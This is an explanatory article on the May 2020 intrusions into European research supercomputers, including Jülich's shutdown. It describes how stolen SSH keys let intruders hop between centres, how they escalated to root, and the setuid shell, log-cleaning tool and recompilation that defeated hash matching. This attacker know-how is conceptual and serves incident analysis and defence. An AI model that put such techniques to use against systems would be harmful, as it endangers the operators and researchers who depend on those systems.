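# The May 2020 cyberattack on European supercomputers and the shutdown at Jülich

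## How researchers share supercomputers and sign in to them

In May 2020, intruders used stolen login credentials to move between research supercomputers in Europe, gained administrator rights on some and installed malware. The Jülich Supercomputing Centre in western Germany ran one of the largest of these machines, which was open to scientists from across the continent. The centre confirmed a security incident and shut down its JUWELS, JURECA and JUDAC systems, Computing reported in *Supercomputers across Europe compromised by hackers*.

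Dieter Kranzlmüller, director of the Leibniz Supercomputing Centre (LRZ) near Munich, said in LRZ's *Supercomputers offline across Europe* (2020) that the hackers had apparently hijacked user accounts and jumped from local computers to the supercomputer "and then on from centre to centre". That route depends on how scientists share these machines and sign in to them.

### The parts of a supercomputer

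A supercomputer consists of many separate computers, called nodes, connected by a very fast network. In *An Attack on the Nation's Supercomputers*, James Davenport (2026) gives the example of a node with two 24-core processors and 192 GB of memory, which is powerful but not exotic. Davenport, a mathematician and computer scientist, led the University of Bath's response to the 2020 attack.

Users rarely work on the whole machine. They sign in over the internet to a login node. *Accessing the machines, intro* (Strube and Khalfaoui-Hassani, 2025) describes this node to new Jülich users as a normal machine for compiling programs, moving files and writing scripts. The heavy calculation happens on the compute nodes, which have no internet connection of their own, so users have to download any outside dataset on the login node first.

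To get time on the compute nodes, the user submits a job, a short text file that states which program to run, on how many nodes and for how long. The job waits in a queue until the scheduling program (Slurm, at Jülich) finds enough free nodes. It then runs unattended and saves its results in files. According to Strube and Khalfaoui-Hassani, a Jülich job may run for at most 24 hours. In 2020, Bath allowed jobs to run for up to a week.

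Files are kept on central storage that login nodes and compute nodes both reach over the network. A program that a user saves on a login node is therefore available to her job on whichever compute nodes it runs. This is convenient, but it also means the nodes are not isolated from one another.

*High-Performance Computing Security Architecture, Threat Analysis, and Security Posture* (Guo, Chandramouli and colleagues, 2024), a guide from the US standards agency NIST, divides a supercomputer into four zones. Only the access zone, which contains the login nodes, connects directly to outside networks. Many people use this zone at once, and one user can see which commands others type and which jobs they submit.

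### The three Jülich systems

JUWELS was Jülich's flagship supercomputer. According to the centre's description, *JUWELS* (2019), it had run since summer 2018 and served as a national machine for Germany and a top-tier machine for Europe. It had 2,511 standard compute nodes with 48 cores each, 48 more with graphics processors, and 16 login nodes. The centre planned to add a second module, the Booster, during 2020. German scientists applied for time through the Gauss Centre for Supercomputing, an alliance of the national centres at Jülich, Stuttgart and Garching. Other Europeans applied through PRACE, a partnership of 26 countries.

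JURECA was older and more general-purpose. *JURECA* (2018), also by the Jülich centre, reports that it started in July 2015 and lists 1,872 compute nodes in the original cluster, 1,640 in a Booster added in 2017, and 12 login nodes. Nearly 200 projects used it in one six-month period, in fields from climate research to particle physics. From 2018 the centre kept the cluster mainly for researchers at Jülich and RWTH Aachen University, and offered the Booster to researchers in the rest of Germany.

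JUDAC had three nodes for data access, two of them open to users. According to the centre's paper on its storage, *JUST* (2019), it was used to move data in and out of Jülich and let users reach their files while the supercomputers were down for maintenance. When JUDAC closed along with the other two systems, users lost the route that normally stayed open during an outage.

All three systems shared storage, so a user with access to both supercomputers saw the same file systems on each and on JUDAC. One of these, HOME, held users' personal settings, including the public keys that determined who could sign in.

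### Signing in with a key pair

Scientists reach a login node through SSH (Secure Shell), the standard encrypted method for signing in to a remote computer. SSH can work with passwords, but Davenport notes that quoting one for every file transfer and every remote job gets very tedious. Most of the tedium goes away with a key pair, which works like this:

1. On her own computer, the user runs the program ssh-keygen. It creates two mathematically linked files, a private key and a public key, and asks for a passphrase with which to encrypt the private one. She can leave the passphrase empty.
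2. She copies the public key to each supercomputer that she wants to enter. On a typical system, such as the one in GSI's *Key Authentication*, a guide from a German heavy-ion research centre, it joins a list in her home directory, in a file named authorized_keys.
3. When she connects, her computer uses the private key to produce a signature, and the login node checks that signature against the public key. A password has to travel to the remote machine for checking. The private key and its passphrase never do, as TU Darmstadt points out in *Upload of and Login by ssh Public Key* (2025).
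4. If she has set a passphrase, she types it on her own side to unlock the private key. A helper program, the SSH agent, can remember it for a while.

The passphrase matters when somebody copies the private key file. In *Securely accessing remote Linux machines*, written for University of Sheffield users days after the attacks, Will Furnass (2020) explained that a thief can't use an encrypted key file without the passphrase, but can use an unencrypted one to sign in as its owner.

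The supercomputer centre cannot control whether users protect their private keys with a passphrase. Users unlock a protected key before anything reaches the login node, and its signature looks exactly like one from an unprotected key. Davenport observes that an administrator holds the user's public key but cannot find out whether the private key is properly protected, or even which machine it is on. Furnass likewise notes that SSH gives administrators no way to force users to set passphrases.

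In its user instructions, *ssh*, the computing centre LRZ forbids empty passphrases on keys that connect different systems and threatens to block anyone who uses one. But LRZ cannot check this from the login, because it does not hold the key file. Organisations outside science also have trouble managing SSH keys. *SSH-Passkeys* (2025), a paper on a possible replacement for these keys, reports that 90% of organisations have no inventory of their SSH keys, and cites earlier studies that agree that leaving key management to users leads to critical mistakes.

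One such mistake is to put the private key on a supercomputer. Furnass tells users not to copy private keys to remote machines, but they might do so anyway because results often have to go from one centre to another. To send them directly, the user signs in to the second centre from the first, and the simplest way to do that is to keep a private key at the first. If a script makes the transfer at night, nobody is there to type the key's passphrase, so it is easier to leave the passphrase empty.

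### Why one researcher has many accounts

This matters mainly because many scientists used several machines. Davenport's table of the machines open to British researchers in 2020 shows why they did.

| Example machine | Tier | Cores | Cost | Machines of this tier in the UK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JUWELS (Jülich) | 0, European | 120,000 | not given | none |
| SuperMUC (Munich) | 0, European | 300,000 | £90 million | none |
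| ARCHER (Edinburgh) | 1, national | 120,000 | £43 million | one |
| Isambard (Met Office) | 2, regional | 12,000 | £5 million | about six |
| Balena (Bath) | 3, university | 3,000 | £1.2 million | about forty |

Each step up the table multiplies the number of cores, at least as far as the national machine, while the number of machines drops from about forty to one. Davenport says that users start at Tier 3 and work up, and that the heaviest users and their research students have accounts on as many machines as they can get. Britain had no Tier 0 machine for general research (though the Met Office's weather computers were that large), so a British group that wanted one had to look to places like Munich or Jülich.

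The large centres also had reason to prefer people with experience elsewhere. Applicants for JURECA had to show that they already knew something about high-performance computing, and a technical review assessed whether they could use many cores efficiently. A small university cluster is an obvious place to learn this, so new users at Jülich were likely to have an account at their home institution already, and perhaps one at a national centre too.

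### What known_hosts and config give away

An intruder with a stolen private key still needs to know which computers accept it. SSH keeps two files in the user's home directory that contain much of this information.

The first is known_hosts. When a user connects to a machine for the first time, SSH displays the machine's fingerprint, a short code derived from its key, and asks whether to continue. If she agrees, SSH records the machine in known_hosts so that it can warn her if an impostor later answers in that machine's place. This helps protect her from eavesdroppers on the network, but it also leaves a list of the systems she has connected to.

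The second file, config, holds shortcuts. The sample that Strube and Khalfaoui-Hassani give their students is a few lines long and contains the nickname "jureca", the full address of the machine, the student's username there, and the location of the private key to use. With these lines in place, the user can log in by typing two words, and so can anyone else who controls her account. A config file can also describe how to reach a machine behind a firewall through an intermediate one. Davenport describes the two files as just what an attacker would hope to find.

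### One break-in, three machines

Suppose a researcher has accounts on her university's cluster, on a national machine and at Jülich. She has made one key pair and put the public key on the national machine and at Jülich. She has also copied the private key, which has no passphrase, to the university cluster so that she can send data from there to the other two systems. An intruder then gets into her account on the university cluster.

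The intruder reads the config file, finds two addresses with two usernames, and signs in to both with the copied key, so one break-in has exposed three machines. Neither the national centre nor Jülich has a software flaw in this example, and the login at each is valid and appears to come from a known user.

The outcome changes with what the researcher keeps on the university cluster:

| Private keys on the university cluster | Machines exposed by a break-in there |
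|---|---|
| One key for both other machines, no passphrase | All three |
| The same key with a strong passphrase | University cluster only, unless the intruder learns the passphrase |
| A separate key for each other machine, both stored there without passphrases | All three |
| Separate keys, with only the national machine's key stored there, without a passphrase | University cluster and national machine |
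| None | University cluster only |

The passphrase does much to protect a copied key file, but an intruder may still get past it. Someone who has copied the file can try guesses on another computer for as long as they like, and Davenport notes that ssh-keygen does not make the usual checks for a strong password. If the researcher types her passphrase on the cluster itself, an intruder who has taken full control of that cluster can also record it.

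Using a separate key for each system limits an intruder's access only if the researcher keeps the keys in different places. An intruder who finds two unprotected keys in the same directory can copy both. Separate keys always make it easier to clean up after a theft, though, because the researcher can cancel one without losing access everywhere else.

If the break-in had happened at Jülich, the intruder would have found only her public key there, which cannot be used to log in. The risk depends on where the private key is stored, and Jülich's administrators cannot see that.

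### Root, and why fixes take time

So far the intruder has one researcher's account and can read whatever she can. Linux, the operating system on these machines, also has an administrator account called root, which can read and change everything on the system. Exploiting a flaw to get from an ordinary user's rights to root's is called privilege escalation.

Even a small machine like Balena at Bath had 400 users. An intruder with root access on such a machine can read all their home directories, including any private keys, known_hosts and config files. Each unprotected key may then let the intruder into another centre, where the same thing can happen again.

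Guo and colleagues explain that most supercomputer file systems rely on each node's operating system to check who may read what. Whoever controls a node's operating system controls that check. They write that, depending on the configuration, root access on a single compute node may be equivalent to root access on all systems in the machine.

Researchers still find flaws of this kind. On 29 April 2026 they disclosed one called Copy Fail, which, according to CERT-EU (2026), the cybersecurity service of the EU institutions, affected every mainstream Linux distribution with a kernel (the core of the operating system) built since 2017. Anyone with an account on an affected machine could become administrator. Many people share a supercomputer, and Heidelberg University's *Service announcement* (2026) described multi-user machines as particularly at risk.

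The remedy is to update the software, but long jobs can delay this. A new kernel normally takes effect only when a node restarts, and a restart kills any job running there. To avoid this, operators can drain the machine by starting no new jobs and waiting for the old ones to finish. Davenport puts the wait at a week or more. NIST noted in its draft *High-Performance Computing Security Overlay* (2025) that jobs may run for longer than an organisation's own deadline for installing a fix.

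The Ohio Supercomputer Center's *Rolling Reboot for Security Fix* (2026) announced that, to fix a kernel flaw in June 2026, login nodes would restart first and compute nodes in turn, without harming running jobs. The work began on 11 June. Six days later 29 nodes had yet to restart, and the centre reported completion on 22 June. Until the last node restarts, a user's job can still run on a node with the old software.

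Penn State ICDS's *Security Advisory 2026-04-30* (2026) records that staff found the cluster vulnerable to Copy Fail on the morning after the disclosure and restarted it rather than leave it exposed. The restart ended every running job. In 2020, Bath updated its machine once a year. Davenport concedes that this has downsides but thinks it is hard to do otherwise when jobs last a week.

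## What the centres recorded: shutdown, warning and return to service

On Thursday 14 May 2020 the Jülich Supercomputing Centre announced that it had shut down JUWELS, JURECA and JUDAC because of an "IT security incident", according to *Supercomputers hacked across Europe to mine cryptocurrency*, a ZDNet article from that week. Rumours had begun by the previous evening, when Steffen (2020), citing a blog, asked a mailing list at RWTH Aachen University at 22:10 whether Jülich was unreachable too.

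It is unclear what the intruders did at Jülich. The centre's announcement, as the press reported it, did not mention accounts or root access. Some other centres gave more detail. DefenseMirror's *Supercomputers in Research Institutes across Germany, UK Hacked* says that the operators of NEMO, a cluster in Freiburg, reported that hackers had used a stolen account and gained root access.

It seems unlikely, though, that Jülich shut down purely as a precaution. Davenport traces the warning that reached ARCHER, Britain's national supercomputer in Edinburgh, back to Jülich. ARCHER's operators describe a warning about an exploit, a way of using a software flaw to break in. Jülich's staff most likely knew of the exploit because they had found traces of it on their own machines, although another centre could have told them. It remains unclear whether the exploit gave anyone root at Jülich.

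Jülich's return date is also unclear. The English list of 2020 press releases from Forschungszentrum Jülich, the supercomputing centre's parent institution, has no headline about the attack or the reopening. The best evidence is RWTH Aachen University's *CLAIX-2018 contributes to the Sars-CoV-2 research* (2020), an article of 23 June in which a displaced scientist describes the outage in the past tense, which suggests that his system was back by then. The article also refers to "parts" of Jülich's systems as unavailable, so the machines may have returned on different days.

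The scientist was Gordon Pipa, a neuroinformatician at the University of Osnabrück, whose group forecast the spread of Covid-19. According to Gauß-Allianz's *GA Infobrief 84*, a newsletter from the association of German computing centres, the group ran its model at Jülich on case numbers from the Robert Koch Institute, Germany's public health agency. The model accounted for infections in neighbouring districts and let readers judge how reliable each forecast was. While Jülich was offline, the group moved its work to CLAIX-2018, the supercomputer in Aachen, with help from staff there.

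Few groups could easily have restarted their work elsewhere. RWTH Aachen University explains that the large German machines specialise in different kinds of work, that scientists tune their programs to one of them, and that some datasets run to terabytes or petabytes. The centres had also isolated their systems so quickly that nobody could back up current data and results first. The Osnabrück group took its inputs from a public agency, which presumably made restarting easier. A group that needed earlier simulation results from the isolated systems would have had to wait.

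If all the standard compute nodes of JUWELS were idle during the closure, Jülich lost about 2.9 million core-hours a day (a core-hour is one core running for an hour). The loss may have been smaller, because a centre can lock its users out while its machine keeps computing, as at least one of Jülich's partners did.

### Closed to users, sometimes still computing

LRZ in Garching told its users on 14 May that it had closed outside access to all its HPC systems, according to the notice reproduced in LMU's *limited remote access* (2020). SuperMUC-NG, its largest machine, kept running jobs, but scientists could not collect the results. LRZ was still cut off on 1 June.

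ARCHER's operators likewise told users that running and queued jobs would continue, according to The Cyber Post. *ARCHER and ARCHER2 SP Quarterly Report* (Simpson, Whiting et al., 2020) gives the machine's utilisation as 83% in April and 80% in May. If the machine had stood idle from 11 to 21 May, its utilisation for the month could not have been much above 68%, so either most jobs did continue or the operators left the closure out of the calculation.

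The Swiss national centre, CSCS, shut its infrastructure on 14 May. In a notice two days later, CSCS (2020) confirmed that it had detected malicious activity and closed outside access, but said the forecasts it computes for the national weather service were unaffected. On 27 May, CSCS (2020) announced that users had access again.

| Centre and system | Closure | Access restored | Jobs during the closure |
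|---|---|---|---|
| Edinburgh, ARCHER | 11 May | 21 May | Probably continued |
| Stuttgart, Hawk | 11 May | After late May, date unclear | Unclear |
| Karlsruhe, ForHLR II and bwUniCluster 2.0 | Mid-May | Mid-June, without SSH keys | Unclear |
| Bath, Balena | 13 May | 22 May | Unclear |
| Garching, SuperMUC-NG | 14 May | After 4 June | Continued |
| Jülich, JUWELS, JURECA and JUDAC | Announced 14 May | Unclear, probably by 23 June | Unclear |
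| Switzerland, CSCS | 14 May | By 27 May | Weather forecasts continued |
| Dresden, Taurus | Announced 14 May | After late May, date unclear | Unclear |

The closures took several days to spread. Duo's *stolen credentials behind supercomputing attacks* reports that ARCHER, Taurus, Hawk and LRZ all went offline within hours on 11 May, but LRZ's own notice to users is dated three days later. The intrusions may have begun much earlier. NEMO's operators thought theirs might have started on 9 January, and LRZ's director, Kranzlmüller, also dated the first observed hacks to the beginning of the year.

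The return to service of Hawk, at the High-Performance Computing Center Stuttgart (HLRS), is the hardest to date. bwHPC's *IT security incident*, a notice from the computing network of the state of Baden-Württemberg, lists Hawk and four other systems as unavailable and gives no date for Hawk's return. More than two weeks after the first closures, Duo still listed it as offline. Hawk was also a new machine that HLRS had not finished installing. In the foreword to HLRS's *Jahresbericht 2020*, the director writes that getting Hawk running took six months longer than planned because of broken supply chains and travel restrictions during the pandemic. The foreword does not mention the attack, so it is unclear how much of the delay the attack caused.

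The ZDNet article also includes a supercomputer in Barcelona, based on a blog post by the security researcher Felix von Leitner, who claimed that a security problem had shut the machine down. The table omits Barcelona because one blog post is too little evidence.

Karlsruhe's supercomputers returned to service with restrictions on access. KIT, the university that runs ForHLR II and bwUniCluster 2.0, reopened both in mid-June under a three-phase plan agreed with the state's other operators (KIT, 2020). In the first phase, nobody could sign in with an SSH key, which shut out unattended scripts. KIT acknowledged that the scientific communities could no longer build the machines into automated workflows. It announced the end of these restrictions on 13 August, after introducing two-factor authentication.

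### Cleaning the machines and readmitting the users

ARCHER's operators left the fullest public account of a recovery. EPCC, the University of Edinburgh's supercomputing centre, took six steps, which Simpson and colleagues list:

1. Reset all user passwords and SSH keys.
2. Change the administrator and system credentials.
3. Add further hardening and protection.
4. Return the local file systems to their state before the compromise.
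5. Scan the mounted file systems for compromised files.
6. Add monitoring for potentially malicious activity.

Steps 4 and 5 treat two kinds of storage differently. EPCC could restore the machine's own files to an earlier state. Users of such machines typically keep their work on mounted storage, and restoring that too would have erased whatever they had produced since then, which is presumably why EPCC scanned it instead. A scan is the weaker remedy because it finds only what the people running it know to look for.

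On 13 May EPCC still hoped to reopen early the following week, Security Magazine reported. It reopened on Thursday 21 May, and users then needed both a password and a key.

Every user now needed a new password and a new SSH key, and the support desk's figures show the effect:

| Requests closed | April | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-service account requests | 226 | 2,476 | 1,633 |
| Other administrative requests | 96 | 203 | 311 |
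| Technical questions | 8 | 7 | 24 |
| All requests | 330 | 2,686 | 1,968 |

Self-service requests in May were eleven times the April figure. EPCC resolved 94.79% of all May requests within two working days, below its 97% target but just above the 94% threshold for breach of contract. Simpson and colleagues attribute the shortfall to the closure, because staff could not complete some requests while the machine was unavailable. Much of the extra load was routine account changes, so the number of requests overstates the staff time involved, although each of those requests also interrupted a researcher.

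LRZ moved more slowly. On 21 May it invalidated every public key that ordinary users had stored on its systems, so they all had to generate new key pairs. According to Duo, LRZ also reported that it had so far found no evidence that the intruders had read or altered ordinary users' data. Five LRZ staff were supporting an investigation by Bavarian police and prosecutors, and LRZ would decide on reopening only after consulting the investigators and its partner centres.

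LRZ planned to let users in only from 8 a.m. to 6 p.m., with new passwords and keys, so that staff could monitor the systems more closely. Jobs run unattended, so scientists could submit work in the afternoon and collect the results the next day, and the machines would lose little capacity overnight. In its newsletter of 4 June, LRZ (2020) still said this would happen "soon". Full operation would take longer because LRZ first had to reinstall the machines and start them up in stages.

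Kranzlmüller thought LRZ's established security procedures had helped with the troubleshooting. The foreword to LRZ's *Jahresbericht 2020* (2022) says the centre's emergency planning for a 2019 certification had concentrated on an IT security incident because a pandemic seemed too far-fetched, though the report's chronicle describes staff preparing a pandemic plan for the same certification. The University of Bath had no specific plan for a security incident on its supercomputer.

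### How the warning travelled

In Davenport's account, the warning went from Jülich to the German branch of Cray, a supercomputer manufacturer, then to Cray's British branch, and from there to ARCHER. Simpson and colleagues confirm the last step. They write that Cray/HPE (Hewlett Packard Enterprise had bought Cray) raised the alarm after finding the footprint of an exploit on ARCHER, and that another site had warned the company about it. They don't name the site, so only Davenport's account places Jülich at the start of the chain.

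The chain worked to the extent that ARCHER closed three days before Jülich announced anything publicly, but it depended on a commercial supplier that had staff in both countries and a reason to pass the message on. Davenport cites it as an example of poor international communication. He also criticises communication within Britain, saying that the operators of the regional Tier 2 machines kept information to themselves, which left universities without a link to them much worse off than Bath.

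Some German centres relied on public sources. In *High performance computers under attack all over Europe* (2020), the University of Cologne's computing centre, RRZK, said it had learned of the attacks from "news services". Its first checks found no compromise, but it still asked its HPC users to change their passwords and generate new keys.

With so little shared information, centres took opposite measures. On the morning of 13 May, the University of Siegen (2020) had already switched off password logins from the internet, while users with a key pair could still sign in from outside. Göttingen's computing centre did the same two days later (GWDG, *Disabling of SSH Login with Password on Login Servers*, 2020). That same day, a research centre in Dresden removed all its users' SSH keys and closed SSH access to the affected systems for a week (HZDR, *Instance-wide removal of SSH public keys*,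 2020).

Siegen and Göttingen were following sound general advice, since keys are normally safer than passwords, but it was poor protection against an attack in which the intruders signed in with stolen keys. In another notice, Göttingen's GWDG addressed part of the problem by asking users to remove any key whose private half they had ever stored on a shared system. GWDG had found no traces of the attack and saw no need to shut down.

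A Swedish centre that the intruders had not hit blocked logins as a precaution. Engström told users in *Security precautions due to recent HPC intrusions abroad* that the centre had done this while details were scarce and had used the time to install updates.

### Eleven days at Bath

At Bath, a small site, the system administrator of the Balena supercomputer received the first warning at 11.23 p.m. on Monday 11 May, according to Davenport's timeline. It was an email with the subject "Issues with ARCHER and (potentially) Cirrus", sent by Balena's manager, who was on paternity leave but still belonged to a national mailing list because of his link with Isambard, a Tier 2 machine.

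The subject line did not suggest that Bath had a problem, and the response began only on Tuesday afternoon. The system administrator, the IT security manager and a research software engineer set up a shared chat and asked Davenport to take charge. An hour later he forwarded a message about "some fairly co-ordinated attack of HPC centres across the UK". By 4.16 p.m. the security manager had found an account with onward access to Balena.

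At 6.04 p.m. the administrator saw no sign that anyone had gained root access, but recommended blocking outgoing connections from Balena. Davenport agreed three minutes later. The block protected other centres against attacks from Bath but did not remove an intruder who was already inside.

On Wednesday morning the team learned that its report to the national response team for higher education had not arrived. Davenport then discovered that the mail system was marking all the incident emails as spam. That afternoon the administrator concluded that intruders had compromised Balena after all. The security manager agreed within half an hour, and at 3.27 p.m. the administrator told users that the machine was offline.

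At 10.06 that night, staff at Isambard suggested disabling all SSH keys because the attack had probably spread through them. Just before midnight, Bath received a description of two files that the intruders had left on another machine. Somebody had posted the same description on a Slack channel for research software engineers the day before.

The hardest decision was whose passwords to reset. Bath used one password per person for almost everything, so an intruder who recorded it on Balena could also open that person's email and coursework. Standard practice was to make all 25,000 people at the university change their passwords. But Bath's first online examinations were due to begin on Monday 18 May, and a mass reset that weekend could have locked students out. Davenport limited the reset to people who had used Balena while it was under attack. His team had no evidence that anyone had recorded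 passwords there but could not rule it out. He later admitted that the team should have been clearer about which users the reset covered.

By 19 May Davenport still did not know which flaw the intruders had used, and told the university's head of research that Balena was staying offline for that reason. Balena ran an old version of Linux, and the company that had assembled the machine had gone into liquidation. The administrator had been trying to rebuild it on a slightly newer version but had problems with the file system. On 20 May the team gave up on the newer version because nobody could promise that it fixed the flaw, and decided to update the old version and reopen with that. Balena returned to service at 3.19 p.m. on Friday 22 May, almost exactly nine days after it closed.

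Communication with senior management went worst. The news had reached the director of digital services but gone no higher, and the head of research first heard of the attack as a rumour, a week after it began. Davenport records that the vice-chancellor was "pretty angry".

### The price of disconnecting at once

One objection to the sudden closures is that the intruders may have been inside some of these machines since January. After four months, giving scientists another day to copy their data would seem to add little risk.

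On the evidence they had at the time, the centres were right to isolate their systems immediately rather than give users a day's notice. Once administrators had started warning each other, the intruders had less reason to stay quiet and more reason to hurry, whether to erase their traces or to move on to other centres. Notice would also have brought a rush of scientists to the login nodes to rescue their files, and an intruder with root access can record what people type there. RWTH Aachen University openly acknowledged the lost backups but still described immediate isolation as a way to avert further damage.

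A more recent case helps explain the length of the 2020 closures. On 30 April 2026 administrators across Europe were responding to the Linux flaw Copy Fail. Sigma2's *Security incident, copy.fail* (2026) shows that Norway's national computing service restricted access that morning and had its three supercomputers patched and back in production by 7.42 p.m. Heidelberg closed its login nodes and reopened them at 4.36 p.m., according to Heidelberg University's *HPC not available due to linux security vulnerability*. Both were patching a known flaw, and neither reported any sign that anyone had exploited it. In 2020 the centres had to find out what intruders had changed, replace thousands of credentials and, at Bath at least, guess which flaw the intruders had used.

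Davenport wrote in June 2026 that people without access to classified information still did not know what the hack was. If Bath had kept Balena offline until its operators understood the attack, the machine would never have returned to service.

Letting jobs run while logins are closed, as LRZ did, saves much of the computing time but is risky. Kranzlmüller said that someone had manipulated LRZ's systems, and his staff were still searching them for inconsistencies while scientists' simulations ran on them. Keeping jobs running also did not help a group like Pipa's, which needed its forecasts before the period they covered.

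## What the malware and logs showed about method, motive and culprit

Most of the public technical evidence about the attacks comes from one advisory, which covered two sets of break-ins. EGI CSIRT, the security incident response team of a European federation of research computing centres, published it on 15 May 2020, the day after Jülich announced its shutdown. The Block's *Academic super-computers targeted by malicious crypto miners* (2020) quotes its main finding, that a malicious group was attacking academic data centres "for CPU mining purposes" and was "hopping from one victim to another using compromised SSH credentials".

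Mining means doing calculations for a cryptocurrency network in return for new coins. The main running cost is electricity, so mining is most profitable on a computer whose electricity someone else pays for. The currency here was Monero, which ordinary processors can mine and whose payments are hard to trace.

Only some of the hijacked machines did any mining. CloudSEK's *Malicious crypto miners compromise academic data centers* (2020) summarises the four roles in the advisory:

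| Role | What the machine did |
|---|---|
| Mining host | Ran a hidden program that mined Monero |
| Mining proxy | Passed traffic from the mining hosts to other proxies and finally to the mining server |
| SOCKS proxy | Relayed the intruders' own connections, which often came through Tor, a network that hides a user's location |
| Tunnel host | Forwarded connections, typically to machines with private addresses that outsiders cannot reach directly |

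A tunnel host would be useful on a supercomputer because the compute nodes have no internet connection of their own. But no centre appears to have publicly confirmed that anyone mined cryptocurrency on its compute nodes.

The Cyber Post reported that in one of the two incidents the mining ran only at night, most likely to avoid detection. Supercomputers run through the night, so this would have hidden the mining from daytime staff but not from automatic monitoring.

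### How the two incidents connect

EGI CSIRT considered the two incidents potentially related, according to Infosecurity Magazine. The first link described in Cado Security's *Recent Attacks Against Supercomputers* (2020) is a hijacked computer at a university in Kraków, from which the intruders logged in during both incidents.

The second link is the mining server's certificate, a file that a server presents to identify itself. Cado thought the attackers probably ran the mining server themselves, because it was not a public server that any miner can join. The same certificate had appeared on eight other servers. One of them was a machine in China from which the intruders had logged in during both incidents, and another belonged to a supercomputer cluster at an American university.

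This is the best public evidence that the people who broke into the research machines were also the miners. It is not proof, because two servers can share a certificate simply by running the same ready-made software.

It is also unclear how much of the mining evidence concerns supercomputers. Cado matched the tools that intruders left on supercomputers to the second incident but described the mining server under the first, although one line of its post assigns the server to the second. If the server belongs to the first incident, the firmest evidence of mining comes from a different set of break-ins than the supercomputer tools.

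### The route from centre to centre

The intruders' route had five steps, and the evidence is better for some than for others:

1. **They obtained a user's credentials.** KIT told its users by email that the attackers had come in with stolen account data, according to BornCity's *Many super Computers in Europe down after hack* (2020). Where the very first stolen credentials came from is not public.
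2. **They signed in to a login node** as that user.
3. **They became root, at least on some machines.** The British warning that reached Bath on 13 May described an intruder who had managed this.
4. **They recorded credentials from outgoing SSH connections.** Engström told Swedish users on 26 May that intruders had used their elevated rights for this. His own centre had escaped, so he was passing on what others had found.
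5. **They signed in at the next centre.** On 19 May Davenport told Bath's head of research that the intruders had apparently leapfrogged from centres where Bath's users also had accounts. He saw strong evidence that the attack had been in Germany before it reached Britain, probably through ARCHER.

The fourth step matters most for users who had protected their keys, because it can capture passphrases too.

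Bath's team dated the start of the attack on Balena to 3 May, eight days before the first warning arrived. The *Spiegel* journalist Patrick Beuth counted at least 11 compromised supercomputers across Europe. Security Boulevard's *11-Plus Supercomputers Hacked With Cryptominers* (2020) quotes a post in which he wrote that the intruders had stolen keys and credentials but, as far as anyone knew, no other data.

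### The two recovered tools

Investigators recovered two small programs from the compromised machines. The first opens a command shell with the rights of root, the administrator account. It relies on setuid, a Linux file permission that makes a program run with the rights of the file's owner, whoever starts it. Root owned this file, so an intruder with any ordinary account on the machine could run the program and gain administrator rights.

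Only root can create a setuid file that belongs to root, so the program does not explain how the intruders first became root. Once they had exploited some flaw and installed the program, they could log in through any stolen account and become root again, even if the centre had since fixed the flaw. The centres could therefore have the program and still not know which exploit the intruders had used.

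The program may also help explain what happened at Jülich. BornCity quotes Felix von Leitner's blog, in which an unnamed source at Jülich said that staff had found a backdoor on several of the centre's HPC systems. If the source was right and the backdoor was this program, someone had root access at Jülich. One anonymous quotation is weak evidence, but it is consistent with Jülich being the first centre to raise the alarm.

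The second tool, which Cado called "quite subtle", removes traces of the intruder from several log files. After it has run, a clean log on that machine is weak evidence that nobody broke in. Records kept elsewhere, such as on network equipment, are better evidence because root access to the supercomputer does not give control over them.

Tillmann Werner, a researcher at the security company CrowdStrike, reported that the intruders compiled the tools, turning source code into runnable programs, on each victim's machine. This weakened one of the quickest ways to search for malware. Administrators often share a file's fingerprint, a short code computed from its exact contents, so that others can look for the same file. But compilers and settings differ between machines, so the same source code produces a slightly different file on each, and even one changed byte gives a completely different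 fingerprint. A centre could therefore search for another centre's fingerprint, find nothing and wrongly conclude that it was safe.

Cado lists six fingerprints for the first tool and eight for the second, all different. The warning that Bath received contained one fingerprint for each tool, but only the log cleaner's is on Cado's list. The match ties the British break-in to the wider set of samples, though it may only mean that somebody in Britain had uploaded that file for analysis.

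Werner published a better test, a pair of search rules that match short byte sequences common to the different versions. Davenport didn't think Bath needed the fingerprints. The first tool's name made it look like font data, and he told his team that nobody had a legitimate reason to have a setuid file with that name.

Users in Germany, Britain, Switzerland and Spain had uploaded the samples to VirusTotal, a service that checks suspicious files, which gives a rough idea of where the victims were. The Spanish upload is consistent with the rumour about Barcelona, but it doesn't confirm a break-in there, because anyone with a copy could have uploaded it.

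### How a guess about the flaw became a fact

Several news reports said the intruders gained root access through CVE-2019-15666, a vulnerability in the Linux kernel. The claim appears to have started with an anonymous comment.

On 13 May somebody who claimed to work in British HPC wrote on the technology forum Slashdot that the intruders might be using one or more methods to become root, "possibly CVE-2019-15666". Cado quoted the comment on 16 May and offered no evidence of its own about the flaw. ZDNet then reported that the attackers "appear to have used" an exploit for it. Slashdot, where the suggestion had first appeared, quoted ZDNet in *Supercomputers Breached Across Europe To Mine Cryptocurrency*, which now linked the claim to a security company. Silicon UK's *Supercomputers Across Europe Shut Down After Crypto-Mining Attacks* omits even the word "appear" from its sentence about the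 flaw and cites Cado as the source.

The claim has some support. The commenter clearly knew something about the attack, because the two network addresses in the comment matched ones that EGI CSIRT published two days later. ZDNet had also spoken to Cado's co-founder, Chris Doman, who may have told its reporter more than the company's post contains. But if Cado had identified the flaw, it would probably have explained how in that technical post, and the commenter, who was closest to the evidence, qualified the claim with "possibly".

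Who deserves blame depends on which flaw the attackers used. A flaw with a 2019 catalogue number was known before the attacks, so centres attacked through it could perhaps have protected themselves by updating sooner. Davenport thinks the exploit was a zero-day, meaning that it used a flaw for which no fix yet existed. In that case, even the most diligent centre would have been exposed. He gives no evidence for this, and a flaw that nobody has publicly identified is hard to date.

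Specialists who knew more did not make the details public. One was Brillault (2020), who worked at CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva. In *Attacking disjoined federation the old way*, a talk for EGI's annual conference in November 2020, Brillault promised to explain how the year's attacks had spread between sites "without going into details".

### Logins from Kraków and China

EGI CSIRT traced logins to the networks of the university in Kraków, Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the China Science and Technology Network. The Slashdot commenter had already posted the two Chinese addresses and told readers they would get "zero guesses" about the country. The comment appeared under a story about an American warning that Chinese hackers were targeting virus research, which probably encouraged the suspicion that China was behind the attack.

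An address in a login record identifies only the last machine an intruder connected through. These intruders signed in to research computers from others they had already hijacked, and they also used relays and Tor. A university machine in Shanghai whose users have accounts abroad would be just as useful to a criminal in Europe as to a Chinese spy. EGI CSIRT regarded all three networks as compromised and counted China among the places with victims. Nobody seems to have concluded from the Kraków logins that Poland was behind the attack, and the Chinese logins are no better evidence that China was.

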